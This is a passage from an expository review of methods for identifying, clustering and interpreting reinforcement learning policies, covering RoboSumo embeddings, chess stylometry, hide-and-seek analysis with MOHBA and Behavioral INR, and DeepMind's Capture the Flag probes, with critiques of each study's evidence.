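The ratio of 0.21 is an average over all agents, so it doesn't mean that the method identifies the right wrestler about 79% of the time. An average can hide a complete failure on some agents. Suppose four policies produce embeddings on a line. Policies A and B both produce 0 and 2, C produces 100 and 102, and D produces 200 and 202. The ratio is below 0.01, far better than anything in the table, even though A and B are indistinguishable.

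Policies can also be identifiable when the ratio shows hardly any separation. *Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used the same ratio in a chasing game, where an encoder had to recognise which of ten policies the predators were following from what their prey observed. After ten time steps the ratio was 0.89, but a classifier trained to name the policy from the embedding was right about 60% of the time, against 10% for guessing. A variant of the encoder, trained without hiding part of the recording, had the same ratio at that point but an accuracy below 40%. A classifier can use a small but consistent difference that barely affects the average distance.

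Grover and colleagues used the embeddings of both wrestlers to predict whether a RoboSumo match ended in a win, a loss or a draw, and reported accuracies between 56% and 73%. They did not publish how often the nearest embedding belonged to the right wrestler.

One experiment tested whether the embeddings contain useful information about an opponent. New wrestlers given their opponent's embedding as an extra input won more often against opponents they had not trained with than new wrestlers without it. The wrestlers given embeddings performed worse when they received a different opponent's embedding or a list of zeros instead. The embedding therefore affected how well they fought, but a wrestler could benefit from knowing an opponent's general type without being able to tell which of the 25 it was.

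### Order, opponents and situations

Because the encoder averages over time steps, shuffling the steps of a match would not change its embedding. A wrestler that charges and then circles could look the same as one that does the reverse. The observations include velocities, so the encoder has some information about movement from moment to moment, but none about the plan of a whole match. This is a particular problem for policies with memory, which Grover and colleagues leave to future work.

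Ma and colleagues criticise the averaging and replace it with attention, a mechanism that learns to give more weight to some time steps than others. By step 50 their ratio was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for a version that averaged. This is evidence that some moments of an episode are more informative than others. But both versions processed the steps in order before combining them, so the comparison is little evidence of how much an encoder loses by ignoring order.

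A wrestler's observations include the positions of its opponent's body, so the encoder might represent the opponent, or the kind of match that two particular wrestlers produce, instead of the wrestler it is supposed to describe. In the test with five unseen wrestlers, each wrestler has ten matches against each of the other four. Suppose the encoder encoded only the opponent, placing matches against the same opponent at one point and different opponents equally far apart. Two matches by one wrestler have the same opponent in a quarter of cases, and two matches by different wrestlers do in three cases out of sixteen. The ratio of same-wrestler to different-wrestler distances would then be 0.75 divided by 0.8125, or about 0.92. If the encoder instead gave each wrestler a separate point for each of its opponents, with all points equally far apart, the ratio would be 0.75.

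The published 0.21 is far below either figure, so the encoder must have learned a lot about the wrestlers themselves. The pairing may still account for part of the result. One could check this by measuring the distance between a wrestler's matches only where the opponents differ.

The same study found some evidence that the opponent matters. The new wrestlers did better with embeddings from matches among the original wrestlers than with embeddings from their own recent matches against the same opponent. Grover and colleagues suggest that opponents may have behaved differently against the new wrestlers in ways the encoder did not fully capture.

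Even an embedding that ignores the opponent may describe where an agent tends to be rather than how it chooses its actions. For example, a wrestler that spends most of its time near the edge of the ring is easy to recognise from its position, but this cue fails when a stronger opponent keeps it in the middle. Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, call such cues shortcuts. They tested several encoders, trained without policy labels, on recordings of a simulated hopping robot controlled by different checkpoints. In the original recordings, a simple classifier could identify the checkpoint perfectly from the embeddings of all four main methods. The encoders did not need to learn how each checkpoint acted, because the checkpoints often visited different states.

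Kang and Narasimhan then made the recordings longer and tested the encoders on states that had not appeared in training. In the largest version, accuracy fell to between 50% and 76% for three of the methods. Only their method, which fits a rule mapping states to actions for each episode, stayed at 100%. These are averages over two training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. One of the methods whose accuracy fell predicted the robot's actions slightly better than theirs did, so here too a method could predict actions well without identifying policies well.

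The imitation term in Grover's objective only partly protects against shortcuts. It rewards the encoder for helping to predict actions, but if the imitation network has memorised how each training agent behaves, any cue that reveals the agent's identity will help predict them.

### Recognising chess players by their moves

Identifying a decision-maker from decisions alone is called behavioural stylometry, after stylometry, the study of authorship from writing style. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied it to human chess players in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* and, unlike Grover and colleagues, measured how often the method identified the right player.

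The encoder turns each move into a list of numbers, marks its place in the move order, and combines the moves into one embedding per game. The average of these embeddings across a player's games represents the player. The training loss comes from speaker-recognition research and resembles the triplet loss, except that it compares each game's embedding with players' averages. The training data was 63.7 million games by 16,181 players on the chess website Lichess.

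In the main test, the method received 100 games by an unknown player and 100 labelled games by each of 2,844 candidates, and named the candidate with the nearest average. It correctly identified 86% of 578 players who had not appeared in training, compared with 0.04% expected from guessing. Accuracy levelled off at around 50 games per player. When all 41,184 players in the data set were candidates, accuracy was 54%.

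The 86% accuracy is for games with the first 15 moves removed. Accuracy rose to 98% with complete games, but a much simpler method that used only a player's first five moves reached 93%. Many players memorise a few openings and repeat them, so a method can identify them from the opening without learning much about how they make decisions. A wrestling policy could similarly be identified by the corner it usually occupies.

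Openings still influenced the embeddings after the opening moves were removed, because an opening shapes the positions that follow. Strong players' embeddings grouped by preferred first move. When the researchers split one player's games as White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the two halves were on average as far apart as two different players. Someone who changed openings on a second account would therefore be harder to recognise, even if their middlegame judgement stayed the same.

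For highly ranked players, accuracy fell to 31% among 2,157 candidates. The encoder was trained on amateurs, while these players were much stronger and half of them came from another website. Adding thousands of amateurs to the candidates barely changed accuracy, so the encoder could distinguish strong players from amateurs but had trouble telling strong players apart. An encoder trained on early checkpoints of a policy might have the same problem with later checkpoints.

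The unknown player was also always among the candidates, so the test did not measure whether the method could reject a player who was not on the list.

### Steering a hider to where policies differ

An observer can put an agent that is still playing into situations that reveal its policy, which isn't possible with a chess player's past games. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot seeker that tries to do this in hide-and-seek. The seeker has a policy bank, a list of routes the hider might be following, each leading to a different hiding place. Whenever it sees the hider move, it uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the route.

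In many places these observations do little to distinguish the policies because several routes share a corridor. The researchers therefore compute, for every cell of the map, how much the policies in the bank disagree about the next move. They compare the policies two at a time and add up the differences. If three routes pass through a corridor in the same direction, the total is zero. At a junction where two turn left and one turns right, two of the three pairs disagree. The researchers call a cell a critical decision point if its total exceeds a threshold.

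The seeker plans five steps ahead and weighs getting closer to the hider against driving it towards one of these decision points. It also has to avoid being seen at the wrong moment, because a hider that spots it abandons its route and makes a fixed evasive manoeuvre, which reveals little about where it was going. The seeker therefore shows itself to make the hider flee towards a decision point, then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes when it resumes its route.

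The hiders were human-controlled only in a limited sense. In the simulated games, a program stood in for the human and followed a route from a bank of six to eight policies. In the trials with real robots, a researcher steered the hider with a game controller but also followed a policy from the bank. Neither set-up shows how the seeker would cope with a person who made up a route, changed their mind or tried to mislead it.

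The seeker caught the hider sooner than two alternative seekers did in all four simulated environments. With real robots, it took 27 time steps on average over five trials for each of six policies. A seeker that explored at random while updating its beliefs took 39 steps longer, and one that planned ahead only to get closer to the hider took 24 steps longer. The latter kept triggering the evasive manoeuvre, after which its beliefs about the route became inaccurate.

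Time to capture measures identification only indirectly. A seeker that stays out of sight can catch a hider more easily whether or not it has worked out the hider's route, so part of the advantage may not come from identification. Ghose and colleagues chose this measure because the seeker updates its beliefs only when the hider is visible, which makes accuracy at each time step hard to interpret. They could still have recorded the probability that the seeker assigned to the true route after each sighting. If that probability rose faster near decision points, that would be direct evidence that steering the hider there helps to identify its policy.

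## Sorting hide-and-seek recordings without policy labels

To train their wrestling encoder, Grover and colleagues had to know which episodes came from the same agent. Recordings collected over many training runs may not have labels identifying the agent. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for sorting them anyway, the Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer, or MOHBA. It uses only the recorded states and actions, not the rewards or the agents' networks, whereas an earlier study of Capture the Flag clustered the activity inside the networks. The researchers tested MOHBA on several simulated tasks, including hide-and-seek games played by checkpoints that OpenAI had released.

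### Two levels of hidden variables

MOHBA models each recording as the result of two levels of hidden variables, which are not in the recording and have to be inferred. One variable, w, describes the agents' joint behaviour in the episode, such as hiders sitting in a fort while seekers search outside. Each agent i has its own variable, zᵢ, whose likely values depend on w. The agent's actions depend on zᵢ and the current state. Each variable is a list of four or eight numbers that stays fixed for the whole episode.

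In this model, the joint variable affects an agent's actions only through that agent's own variable. Omidshafiei and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that agents in most multi-agent systems act on local information after training.

Two encoders estimate the variables from a recording, one for w and one for the agents' zᵢ. Unlike Grover's encoder, which averages over time steps, both process the steps in order, forwards and backwards. Each encoder produces a probability distribution, which can express uncertainty about the value. Training maximises

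E[ Σₜ Σᵢ log πᵢ(aᵢₜ | sₜ, zᵢ) ] − β E[ Σᵢ D(q(zᵢ | τ) ‖ p(zᵢ | w)) + D(q(w | τ) ‖ p(w)) ]

where τ is the recording, aᵢₜ is agent i's action at time t, and sₜ is the state. The encoders' distributions are marked q, and p marks what the model expects before it has the recording. E is an average over recordings and over values drawn from the encoders.

The sum of logarithms is the reconstruction term. Its policies πᵢ are imitations that MOHBA learns, and the term is higher when they give the recorded actions a higher probability. As in Grover's method, all the agents share one imitation network, with an index number to distinguish them, so the network needs zᵢ to specify which behaviour to produce. With this term alone, the encoders could give each recording an arbitrary code, and similar recordings might end up far apart.

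The divergence D(q ‖ p) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, it is half the squared distance between their centres, so it is 0 if they coincide and 2 if the centres are 2 apart. The agent-level divergence compares the value of zᵢ inferred from the recording with the value expected from w. It is small if the joint behaviour predicts what the agent does, which ties the two levels together. The joint divergence compares the inferred w with a mixture of eight bell curves, which favours sorting the recordings into a few groups. β weights both divergences, and the researchers kept it small, at 0.0001 or 0.01.

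The arena's physics does not depend on the hidden variables, so the transition probabilities drop out of the objective, as they do in Bayes' rule.

### Three joint behaviours in a coordination game

The benefit of two levels is easiest to see in a game where two agents move around a plane containing two circular regions, A and B. At each of 50 time steps, both agents receive the reward in this table.

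| | Agent 1 in A | Agent 1 in B | Agent 1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 0 in A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 0 in B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 0 elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained 50 pairs of agents independently and saved 20,000 games throughout training. Each agent learned to go to A in some runs and to B in others. This allows four combinations, but w formed only three main clusters: both agents in A, agent 0 in A with agent 1 in B, and agent 0 in B with agent 1 in A. The fourth combination, with both in B, earns nothing, so the agents had no reason to settle on it. Clustering each agent separately would have shown that both used A and B, but not which combinations occurred.

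A model does not need two levels to find the three clusters. Omidshafiei and colleagues also trained a flat version with only the joint variable, and its plots showed the same three. On average, trajectories were equally close to their cluster's mean in both versions. The flat version predicted the agents' actions less accurately, with an error of 5.0 compared with 2.4. It also has no agent-level variables, so it is much harder to connect a change in joint behaviour to one agent.

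Interpreting one of the training runs required that connection. The pair kept switching between two of the joint clusters, and the agent-level variables showed that agent 0 had settled on one behaviour while agent 1 alternated. Agent 0 must have been going to A, because the only two clusters that share a behaviour for agent 0 are the ones where it is in A. When agent 0 is in A, agent 1 earns 1 per step in either region, so the reward curve would hardly have shown the switches.

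The variables show whose behaviour changed, but not why. Agent 1 may have drifted between two equally good options, or it may have responded to changes in agent 0's path that were too small to put that path in a different cluster. Freezing agent 0's weights and continuing to train agent 1 would help separate these explanations. If the switching stopped, agent 0's continued learning had probably contributed to it.

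### Four checkpoints and 400 recordings

For hide-and-seek, the researchers used four checkpoints that OpenAI had labelled with the first four of the six stages: running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. Each checkpoint played 100 games of two hiders against two seekers, starting from random positions and lasting 200 time steps. The researchers shuffled the 400 recordings, trained MOHBA on them without the labels, and then plotted the inferred variables, colouring each point by its checkpoint.

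Omidshafiei and colleagues report that the clusters match the human labels well, both for the joint variable and for the individual agents. Running and chasing was especially easy to separate in the seekers' variables. Fort building lay slightly closer to ramp defence than ramp use did, although ramp use comes between them in training. The distance between two clusters therefore does not reliably indicate how much training separates two checkpoints.

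The researchers suggest that fort building and ramp defence look similar because the seekers can't easily find the hiders in either case. The similarity could also arise because hiders who lock the ramps also build forts. The researchers' explanation fits the results better, because they report the similarity for the joint variable and the seekers' variables but do not mention it for the hiders.

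All of this evidence comes from looking at plots. The paper doesn't report what share of hide-and-seek recordings MOHBA put in the right group. Its only classification accuracies come from a simpler game in which three agents climb hills. There, a small network that received only w predicted how far apart the agents finished with 54% accuracy and their total reward with 61% accuracy. Each prediction had five classes, so random guessing would give 20%.

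The colours in a plot also help viewers see boundaries they might otherwise miss. A fairer test would group the 400 points without using the labels, then count how many recordings carry the most common label in their group. Someone with an unlabelled archive would also have to decide how many groups there are, which MOHBA does not determine. In tests on a simulated running cheetah, longer lists of hidden numbers tended to produce more joint clusters, and a higher β made the clusters overlap more.

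The test had exactly one checkpoint for each strategy, so even a perfect score would not show whether MOHBA had sorted the recordings by policy or by strategy. Adding a second fort-building checkpoint, perhaps from a training run with a different random seed, could show which. MOHBA would be sorting by strategy if it grouped the two checkpoints' games together, and picking up something more specific to each policy if it separated them.

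### Whose behaviour a cluster describes

A seeker's cluster may reflect what the hiders did. In the paper's equations, each agent's encoder receives the whole recording. The published code limits the encoder to that agent's own states and actions, but in hide-and-seek those states include the other three agents, the boxes and the ramp. If the ramp sits motionless in a far corner, the seeker's encoder could group the recording with examples of ramp defence without using anything the seeker did.

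The agent-level divergence makes this more likely, because it trains the encoder to make each agent's variable predictable from the joint one. The seeker's real behaviour also depends on its opponents. A seeker facing a closed fort may wander outside whether or not its network has learned to use ramps.

The hide-and-seek test could not reveal the problem because all four agents in a game ran the same checkpoint, so hiders and seekers always shared a label. Playing each of the four checkpoints as hiders against each of the four as seekers would give sixteen pairings. The seekers' variables would describe the seekers if they grouped by the seekers' checkpoint regardless of the hiders'. If they grouped by the hiders' checkpoint instead, MOHBA would mainly have detected what the hiders had done to the arena.

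The results for the simulated cheetah are less open to this objection. One agent controls the back leg and another controls the front leg. Each agent's state describes only the three joints it controls. In two of the gaits that MOHBA separated, the back-leg variables were close together and the front-leg variables were far apart. The researchers lined up images of the cheetah's torso and found the same pattern: the back leg moved similarly in both gaits, while the front leg stayed much closer to the head in one. Each leg still affects the other's joints because they share a body, but an encoder cannot read the other leg's position directly from an agent's state.

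### Recordings that fit more than one grouping

Sometimes the recordings fit more than one grouping. For example, in three recordings of agents in a maze, one agent might turn left at the first junction, another might turn right there, and a third might start elsewhere and never reach that junction. If policies are deterministic and have no memory, the first two recordings must come from different policies. The third could come from either of those policies or from another one.

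*Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, 2025) identifies this kind of ambiguity as a central difficulty of sorting recordings by policy. One of the paper's algorithms alternates between training an imitation policy on each group of recordings and moving every recording to the group whose policy gives its actions the highest probability. This resembles policy identification by Bayes' rule, except that the algorithm has to learn the candidate policies from the same recordings. Hu proves that the algorithm stops after a finite number of steps, but also that quite different groupings can be equally valid, so the grouping it stops at may not be the true one.

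### Fitting a function to each episode

Kang and Narasimhan ask more directly whether a policy can be identified from unlabelled episodes. Their experiments with a hopping robot showed that an encoder can often identify a policy by the states it visits without representing how the policy chooses actions. They designed their own method, Behavioral INR, to represent that choice. INR stands for "implicit neural representation", a computer vision technique that stores an image as a function that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. For a policy, the function takes a state and returns an action.

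All episodes share one network for this function, and each episode has its own embedding, a list of 64 numbers that adjusts the activity in the network's layers. Training finds the shared weights and the embeddings together. When a new episode arrives, the weights stay fixed and an optimiser adjusts only the new embedding, over 40 steps, to match the network's output to the recorded actions. Behavioral INR therefore chooses an embedding by how well it reproduces the actions in the states where they occurred. MOHBA's encoders instead calculate an embedding directly from a recording, so any regularity in the states can influence it.

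Kang and Narasimhan compared it with six alternatives. Three were encoders from the same general family as MOHBA's flat version, but with different internal designs. Two used past states and actions to adjust either a network that maps states to actions or a diffusion model, which produces actions by gradually removing noise. The last counted how often each of 64 typical combinations of state and action appeared in an episode.

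The researchers evaluated the embeddings by training a linear classifier on labelled examples to predict the policy. High accuracy means that the embeddings contain the policy's identity in a simple form, but not that an analyst without labels would find the right groups.

The table gives the classifier's accuracy in tests where the policies acted in a different range of situations from those in training. The researchers reported only three of the alternatives for the hopper. They published two different sets of figures for chess and for the robot arms, so the table shows both.

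| Data | Identity to recover | Behavioral INR | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, unfamiliar states | Checkpoint | 100% | 76% |
| Hopping robot, training and test states swapped | Checkpoint | 74% | 72% |
| Artificial functions | Function | 61% | 61% |
| Formula One telemetry | Driver | 19% | 15% |
| Robot arms controlled by people | Operator | 50% or 67% | 100% or 67% |
| Online chess | Player | 35% or 50% | 49% or 70% |

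The higher figures for chess come from a comparison with all six alternatives, and the lower ones from a comparison with three. Behavioral INR trails in both.

Behavioral INR clearly leads only in the test with the hopping robot in unfamiliar states. When the researchers swapped the training and test states, the lead almost disappeared, and nearest-neighbour matching identified about 99% or more of the episodes with all four methods tested. On the artificial functions, one alternative tied with Behavioral INR under the linear classifier and beat it at nearest-neighbour matching, by 59% to 48%. In a sixth data set, from a simple video game, nearly every method was close to perfect.

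Kang and Narasimhan conclude that their method helps most when identity depends on a complicated relationship between continuous states and actions. Chess has discrete moves, repeated openings and many positions with several nearly equivalent moves, so an encoder that picks up habits may do better there.

The Formula One data has 21 drivers, so guessing would be right 4.8% of the time. Accuracy was well above that at 19%, but fell to 5% when the training and test races were swapped. The track was also easier to identify from the embeddings than the driver was. The problem with MOHBA's seekers is similar, since in both cases the situation may be easier to recognise than how the agent responds to it.

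The study covers only single agents and assumes that each episode has one fixed policy. Kang and Narasimhan leave teams to future work because a team's policy may depend on joint observations and messages. OpenAI's hide-and-seek network would be a hard case even with a separate embedding for each agent. A hider and a seeker can run the same weights, but their observations always differ in the entry that identifies their team. Their recordings therefore sample separate parts of one function, and the recorded actions may not show that the parts belong together.

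### Splitting one episode into behaviours

A single embedding also mixes together what an agent does at different times. In one game, a hider may drag boxes, lock a ramp and then sit still. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) instead divides episodes into shorter behaviours. A network converts each stretch of states and actions into one of a limited set of codes, from which it predicts the states that follow. A clustering algorithm then groups the codes by how often one follows another and how similar they are, and each group is treated as a behaviour.

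To attribute an action, the researchers train a separate imitation model on the segments for each behaviour. They give every model the current state and choose the behaviour whose model predicts the action closest to the one the agent took. In the submarine game Seaquest, the method found ten behaviours, including moving left, moving right and refilling oxygen. It also found ten for a running cheetah and twelve in a small grid world with lava.

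People named these groups after watching examples, and gave several of them vague names such as "exploration variety". The researchers also tuned the clustering to produce groups that people could interpret, so the clear names are partly a result of that choice. They describe the attributions as highly accurate but give no accuracy figure. The printed formula for linking codes gives stronger links to codes that are further apart, although the stated aim is to group similar ones. All the experiments involve single agents. In hide-and-seek, the method could at least separate the preparation phase from the search, but labelling what an agent was doing may not identify its policy, because several policies can produce the same behaviour.

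### Tracing a decision to training recordings

Clusters and segments do not show where a policy learned its behaviour, but *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for estimating this in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed collection of recordings. The method converts the recordings into embeddings, groups them, and estimates how much a decision depends on each group. *TREX* (2026) describes the procedure as training further policies with particular recordings removed and attributing any change in behaviour to the missing recordings.

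With a fixed archive of hide-and-seek games, for example, a researcher could remove every game in which a seeker climbs a ramp and train a new policy on the rest. If its hiders no longer locked ramps, the removed games would have contributed to ramp defence. Because this method changes the training data, it can provide causal evidence that clustering cannot. But retraining with a different random seed may also change a decision, so the researcher would need several runs with and without the games. Removing one group of games may also have no effect if hiders can learn the same behaviour from another group. Each group would then appear unimportant when removed alone, even if removing both would eliminate the behaviour.

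Deshmukh and colleagues also asked people to do the attribution themselves in a simple grid world. Participants were wrong, on average, about what had influenced a decision 30% of the time, and they overlooked important recordings. The researchers cite this as a reason to use automated attribution. The result is evidence that people find the task difficult, but not that the automated answers are correct.

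Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories': A Reproducibility Study*, re-examined the original paper's main claims, including that training on fewer recordings lowers the estimated value of the starting state, meaning the total reward the policy can expect from there. Such a drop would show that the removed recordings were useful overall, but not that they were responsible for a particular decision. Establishing that requires comparing the actions that policies trained with and without those recordings choose in the same state.

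Self-play complicates attribution further because the policy generates its own training data. If a researcher removes the first games in which seekers climb ramps, the next update produces slightly different seekers, which then play different games, so there is soon no fixed dataset to remove games from. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) extends data attribution to this online setting with a local method. Applied to a short stretch of hide-and-seek training, such a method might identify the games that first made hiders more likely to lock a ramp. To explain why ramp defence appeared at all, a researcher would still need to rerun the training from an earlier checkpoint with different opponents.

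## Tracing Capture the Flag tactics to a policy's internals and training

A researcher who has the trained networks and controls the training can look for the source of a tactic in evidence that recordings don't contain. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind did this with 30 policies that learned to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. They decoded game information from the networks' internal activity, followed tactics through training, and compared the full system with versions that lacked some of its parts. They described the work in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), and the final version appeared in *Science* as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019).

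### Thirty policies with their own rewards

Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. A player scores by touching the flag in the opponents' base and carrying it home, as long as its own team's flag is safe there. Players can also tag opponents, who return to their own base after a delay. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying, which is then "stray" until someone touches it.

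Each policy is a neural network with its own weights. It receives the image on its player's screen 15 times per second and chooses among 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging.

Winning alone is a poor training signal because each game gives one result for 4,500 decisions, and agents trained only on wins and losses learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each policy an internal reward made up of 13 numbers, each setting the reward for one event, such as picking up the flag or conceding a capture. They chose which events counted as good or bad, but the sizes of the numbers varied between policies and changed during training.

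For each game, the system picked four different members of the population, favouring those of similar skill. After about 450,000 games, the agents were stronger than experienced human players. In a tournament on unfamiliar maps, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans.

### Copying and the origin of a tactic

The internal rewards changed through population-based training, a method from an earlier DeepMind paper by Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. The method adjusts hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm that researchers usually choose by hand, such as the size of each update. It trains many networks at the same time and regularly compares them. A network that is doing worse than another copies the better one's weights and hyperparameters. The system then makes small random changes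 to the hyperparameters, and training continues.

In Capture the Flag, a weak member also copied the stronger one's internal reward, and each copied number had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%. According to the preprint, a member was replaced if its estimated chance of winning was below 70%. That can't be quite right, since a member with a 60% chance of winning is the stronger of the two. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) used a threshold of 47% for a population of 32 agents that played simulated soccer.

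Because members copy each other's weights, "member 7" doesn't reliably identify a single policy. Suppose member 7 learns to wait in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. Members 12 and 20 copy its weights, and later member 7 falls behind and copies member 3. Members 12 and 20 now use the tactic without having discovered it, and member 7 no longer has the weights it had when it learned the tactic.

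All members of a population may eventually descend from one initial member. Jaderberg and colleagues found this when they drew family trees for two of their 2017 experiments, one with image-generating networks and one with agents that played Atari games. The number of surviving lines can only fall, because a line that dies out cannot return. If all 30 members of a population use a tactic, they may therefore have inherited it from a single discovery. That would be much weaker evidence that training tends to produce the tactic than 30 separate discoveries.

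A useless tactic can also spread if its network has good aim, because each replacement copies the whole network. A useful tactic may disappear if its benefits take a long time to appear. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that population based training is greedy, which can lead to low performance later in training.

To find where a tactic began, a researcher could save the weights before every replacement, then test a final member's ancestors one at a time to find the earliest that used the tactic. DeepMind's blog post about the experiment (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019, *Capture the Flag*) includes a "genetic tree" of the copying among the 30 members. The post plots the frequency of tactics in separate curves, so it does not link tactics to branches of the tree.

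Even finding the right branch would identify only the policy that first used the tactic. That policy learned it in games with other members of the population, whose play may have made the tactic worthwhile. Those members were all still learning too, whereas DeepMind's later StarCraft II league also included frozen copies of old policies.

Another way to separate inheritance from discovery is to stop copying the weights. The 2017 paper includes a control like this for single-player tasks, with members copying only hyperparameters. If several Capture the Flag members learned to camp without copying weights, each would have learned it from its own games. The control would probably produce weaker players, though. In the 2017 experiments, copying both weights and hyperparameters gave the best results on three of four tasks.

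### Decoding game information from a network

Each agent keeps its memory in a list of numbers called the recurrent state. The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had the flag or had recently seen its teammate. They asked each question about five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 features.

Each feature had its own probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the feature's value from the recurrent state. The probes used logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. They were trained on 4.5 million game situations.

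For the feature "both flags are stray", the probe scored 91% on the full agent and 70% on a baseline trained by self-play. Each score is the chance that the probe assigns a higher probability to a random situation where both flags are stray than to a random one where they aren't, so guessing would score 50%. A simple classifier could get much more information about the flags from the full agent's state. But the two agents also play differently, so if each probe used its own agent's games, part of the gap could arise because one agent got into situations that were easier to classify.

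Jaderberg and colleagues also found single neurons that each tracked a feature, including one that was active when the agent's teammate held the flag. Early in training, after about 45,000 games, this information was spread across the network. By about 200,000 games, a single neuron was enough to recover it.

To find such neurons, the researchers recorded 100 games against scripted bots and looked for the neuron that best predicted each feature with a single cut-off value. A neuron qualified if this rule was right in more than 97% of time steps. That threshold is too easy to reach for rare events. If a teammate held the flag in only 2% of time steps, a rule that always predicted "no" would be right 98% of the time. The paper's plots of how active each neuron was in different situations are better evidence, because an event's rarity does not affect them.

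None of this shows that the agent uses the information to choose its actions. The game displays each flag's status on the screen, so the network may encode it from the image without acting on it. Training also required the network to estimate future reward, and knowing who holds the flag helps with that even if it doesn't affect where the agent goes.

The researchers also measured how strongly small changes in each pixel affected the network's outputs. Its estimate of future reward was sensitive to flags, other players and the on-screen information. This connects the image to an output, but it does not show that the teammate neuron is involved.

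A direct test would hold that neuron at the value it usually takes when no teammate has the flag, while a teammate is in fact carrying it. If the agent stopped protecting its teammate, the neuron would be part of the cause. If nothing changed, the agent might still use the information, because other neurons could encode it too. Researchers have since intervened on cooperative teams in a similar way, by overwriting concepts inside the networks during play.

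### Tactics that rose and fell during training

Probes can detect only the features that someone has thought to test for. To find tactics without defining them first, the researchers cut games into two-second clips and described each time step by 56 yes-or-no facts from the game engine, such as which room the agent was in and who held each flag. A network compressed each clip into 128 numbers, and a statistical model sorted the clips into 32 clusters. Like the later method of Omidshafiei and colleagues, this method requires no policy labels. The clusters depend on the recorded facts, not on the agents' neural activity, which the researchers plotted separately.

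Several clusters matched tactics that human players use, and three of them changed in different ways during training:

- Opponent base camping, or waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, emerged early.
- Teammate following became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared.
- Home base defence became more common again towards the end.

For each version of the agent analysed, the researchers recorded 1,000 games in which two copies played against a pair of scripted bots. The bots were always the same, so changes in behaviour between versions cannot be due to improving opponents in the test games. This is an advantage over the reward curves in hide-and-seek. But the bots were only moderately skilled, and the final agents almost always beat them. Against each other, the agents may have defended, camped or followed teammates at different rates.

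Like the seekers' clusters in hide-and-seek, these clusters mix an agent's choices with its circumstances. If an agent and its teammate happen to take the same corridor, the clip could look like teammate following. One could test for following by steering the teammate elsewhere and checking whether the agent goes after it.

The researchers also compared how often agents and humans showed each behaviour. The human pattern was closest to that of the agents after 200,000 games, less than halfway through training. Similar frequencies don't imply similar policies, because two players may defend their base equally often, one when the opponents have the flag and the other when they don't.

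The return of home base defence coincided with a change in the internal rewards. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training but later shrank, while the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. A larger penalty might well make an agent defend more. But other members of the population were also getting better at capturing flags, which would make defence more valuable even if the penalty stayed the same.

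Copying could also have linked the two changes without either causing the other. A member that copies a stronger one's weights also copies its internal reward. If a successful line happened to have both a large penalty and a habit of defending, both would become more common as the line spread. Four increases of 20% more than double a number, so the rise in the penalty doesn't require many random changes.

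Retraining from a checkpoint saved before defence returned could distinguish between these explanations. One population would continue with the penalty fixed at its old value and another with the penalty doubled. Both would need the same opponents and no copying. If defence returned equally often in both, the larger penalty was not necessary for its return.

The decline of teammate following is open to similar doubts. In their 2019 post, Jaderberg and colleagues say that agents followed teammates less as they learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. That is plausible, since two players who stay together cannot attack and defend at the same time. But a line of agents without the habit could also have replaced the others for an unrelated reason, such as better aim. If the genetic tree showed that the habit faded within several separate lines, its poor value would be the better explanation.

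### Removing parts of the system

In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a system, retrain the system and compare the results. Jaderberg and colleagues trained a series of agents, from a basic one to the full system. They tested most of these in "fetch", a version of the game without opponents, where two copies of an agent collect flags on unfamiliar maps. The scripted bots averaged 14 flags per match there.

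| Agent | What it adds to the previous agent | Flags per match in fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, reward only for the result | Starting point | Not given |
| Self-play with game points | Reward from the standard Quake points | 9 |
| Population with game points | Other policies as partners and opponents, with copying | 14 |
| Population with internal rewards | Reward values that change during training | 23 |
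| Full agent | Two-timescale network | 37 |

The two-timescale network has a fast part, which updates its state at every step, and a slow part, which updates once every 5 to 20 steps, or about one to three times per second at 15 steps per second. The fast part takes in new observations, and training discourages it from straying far from the slow part's predictions. The researchers designed this to improve memory and make sequences of actions more consistent.

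Among the trained agents, only those with the two-timescale network camped in the opponents' base. This is the study's best evidence for where a particular tactic came from, because the researchers changed part of the system and retrained it. It also makes sense that an agent needs some consistency to stay in one place and wait for a flag.

However, the two agents differ in more than the number of timescales. The full agent also had an external memory, which it could write to and read from later, while the ablated agent had a single ordinary recurrent network. The external memory might be what made camping possible. Training an agent with the external memory but only one timescale could test this.

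The ablated agents were also weaker players. Camping requires an agent to reach the opponents' base and survive there, so the ablated agents might have learned it with more training. A fairer comparison would match full and ablated agents by skill instead of by number of games. Camping appeared early in the full agent's training, so a checkpoint from that period could be compared with the ablated agents.

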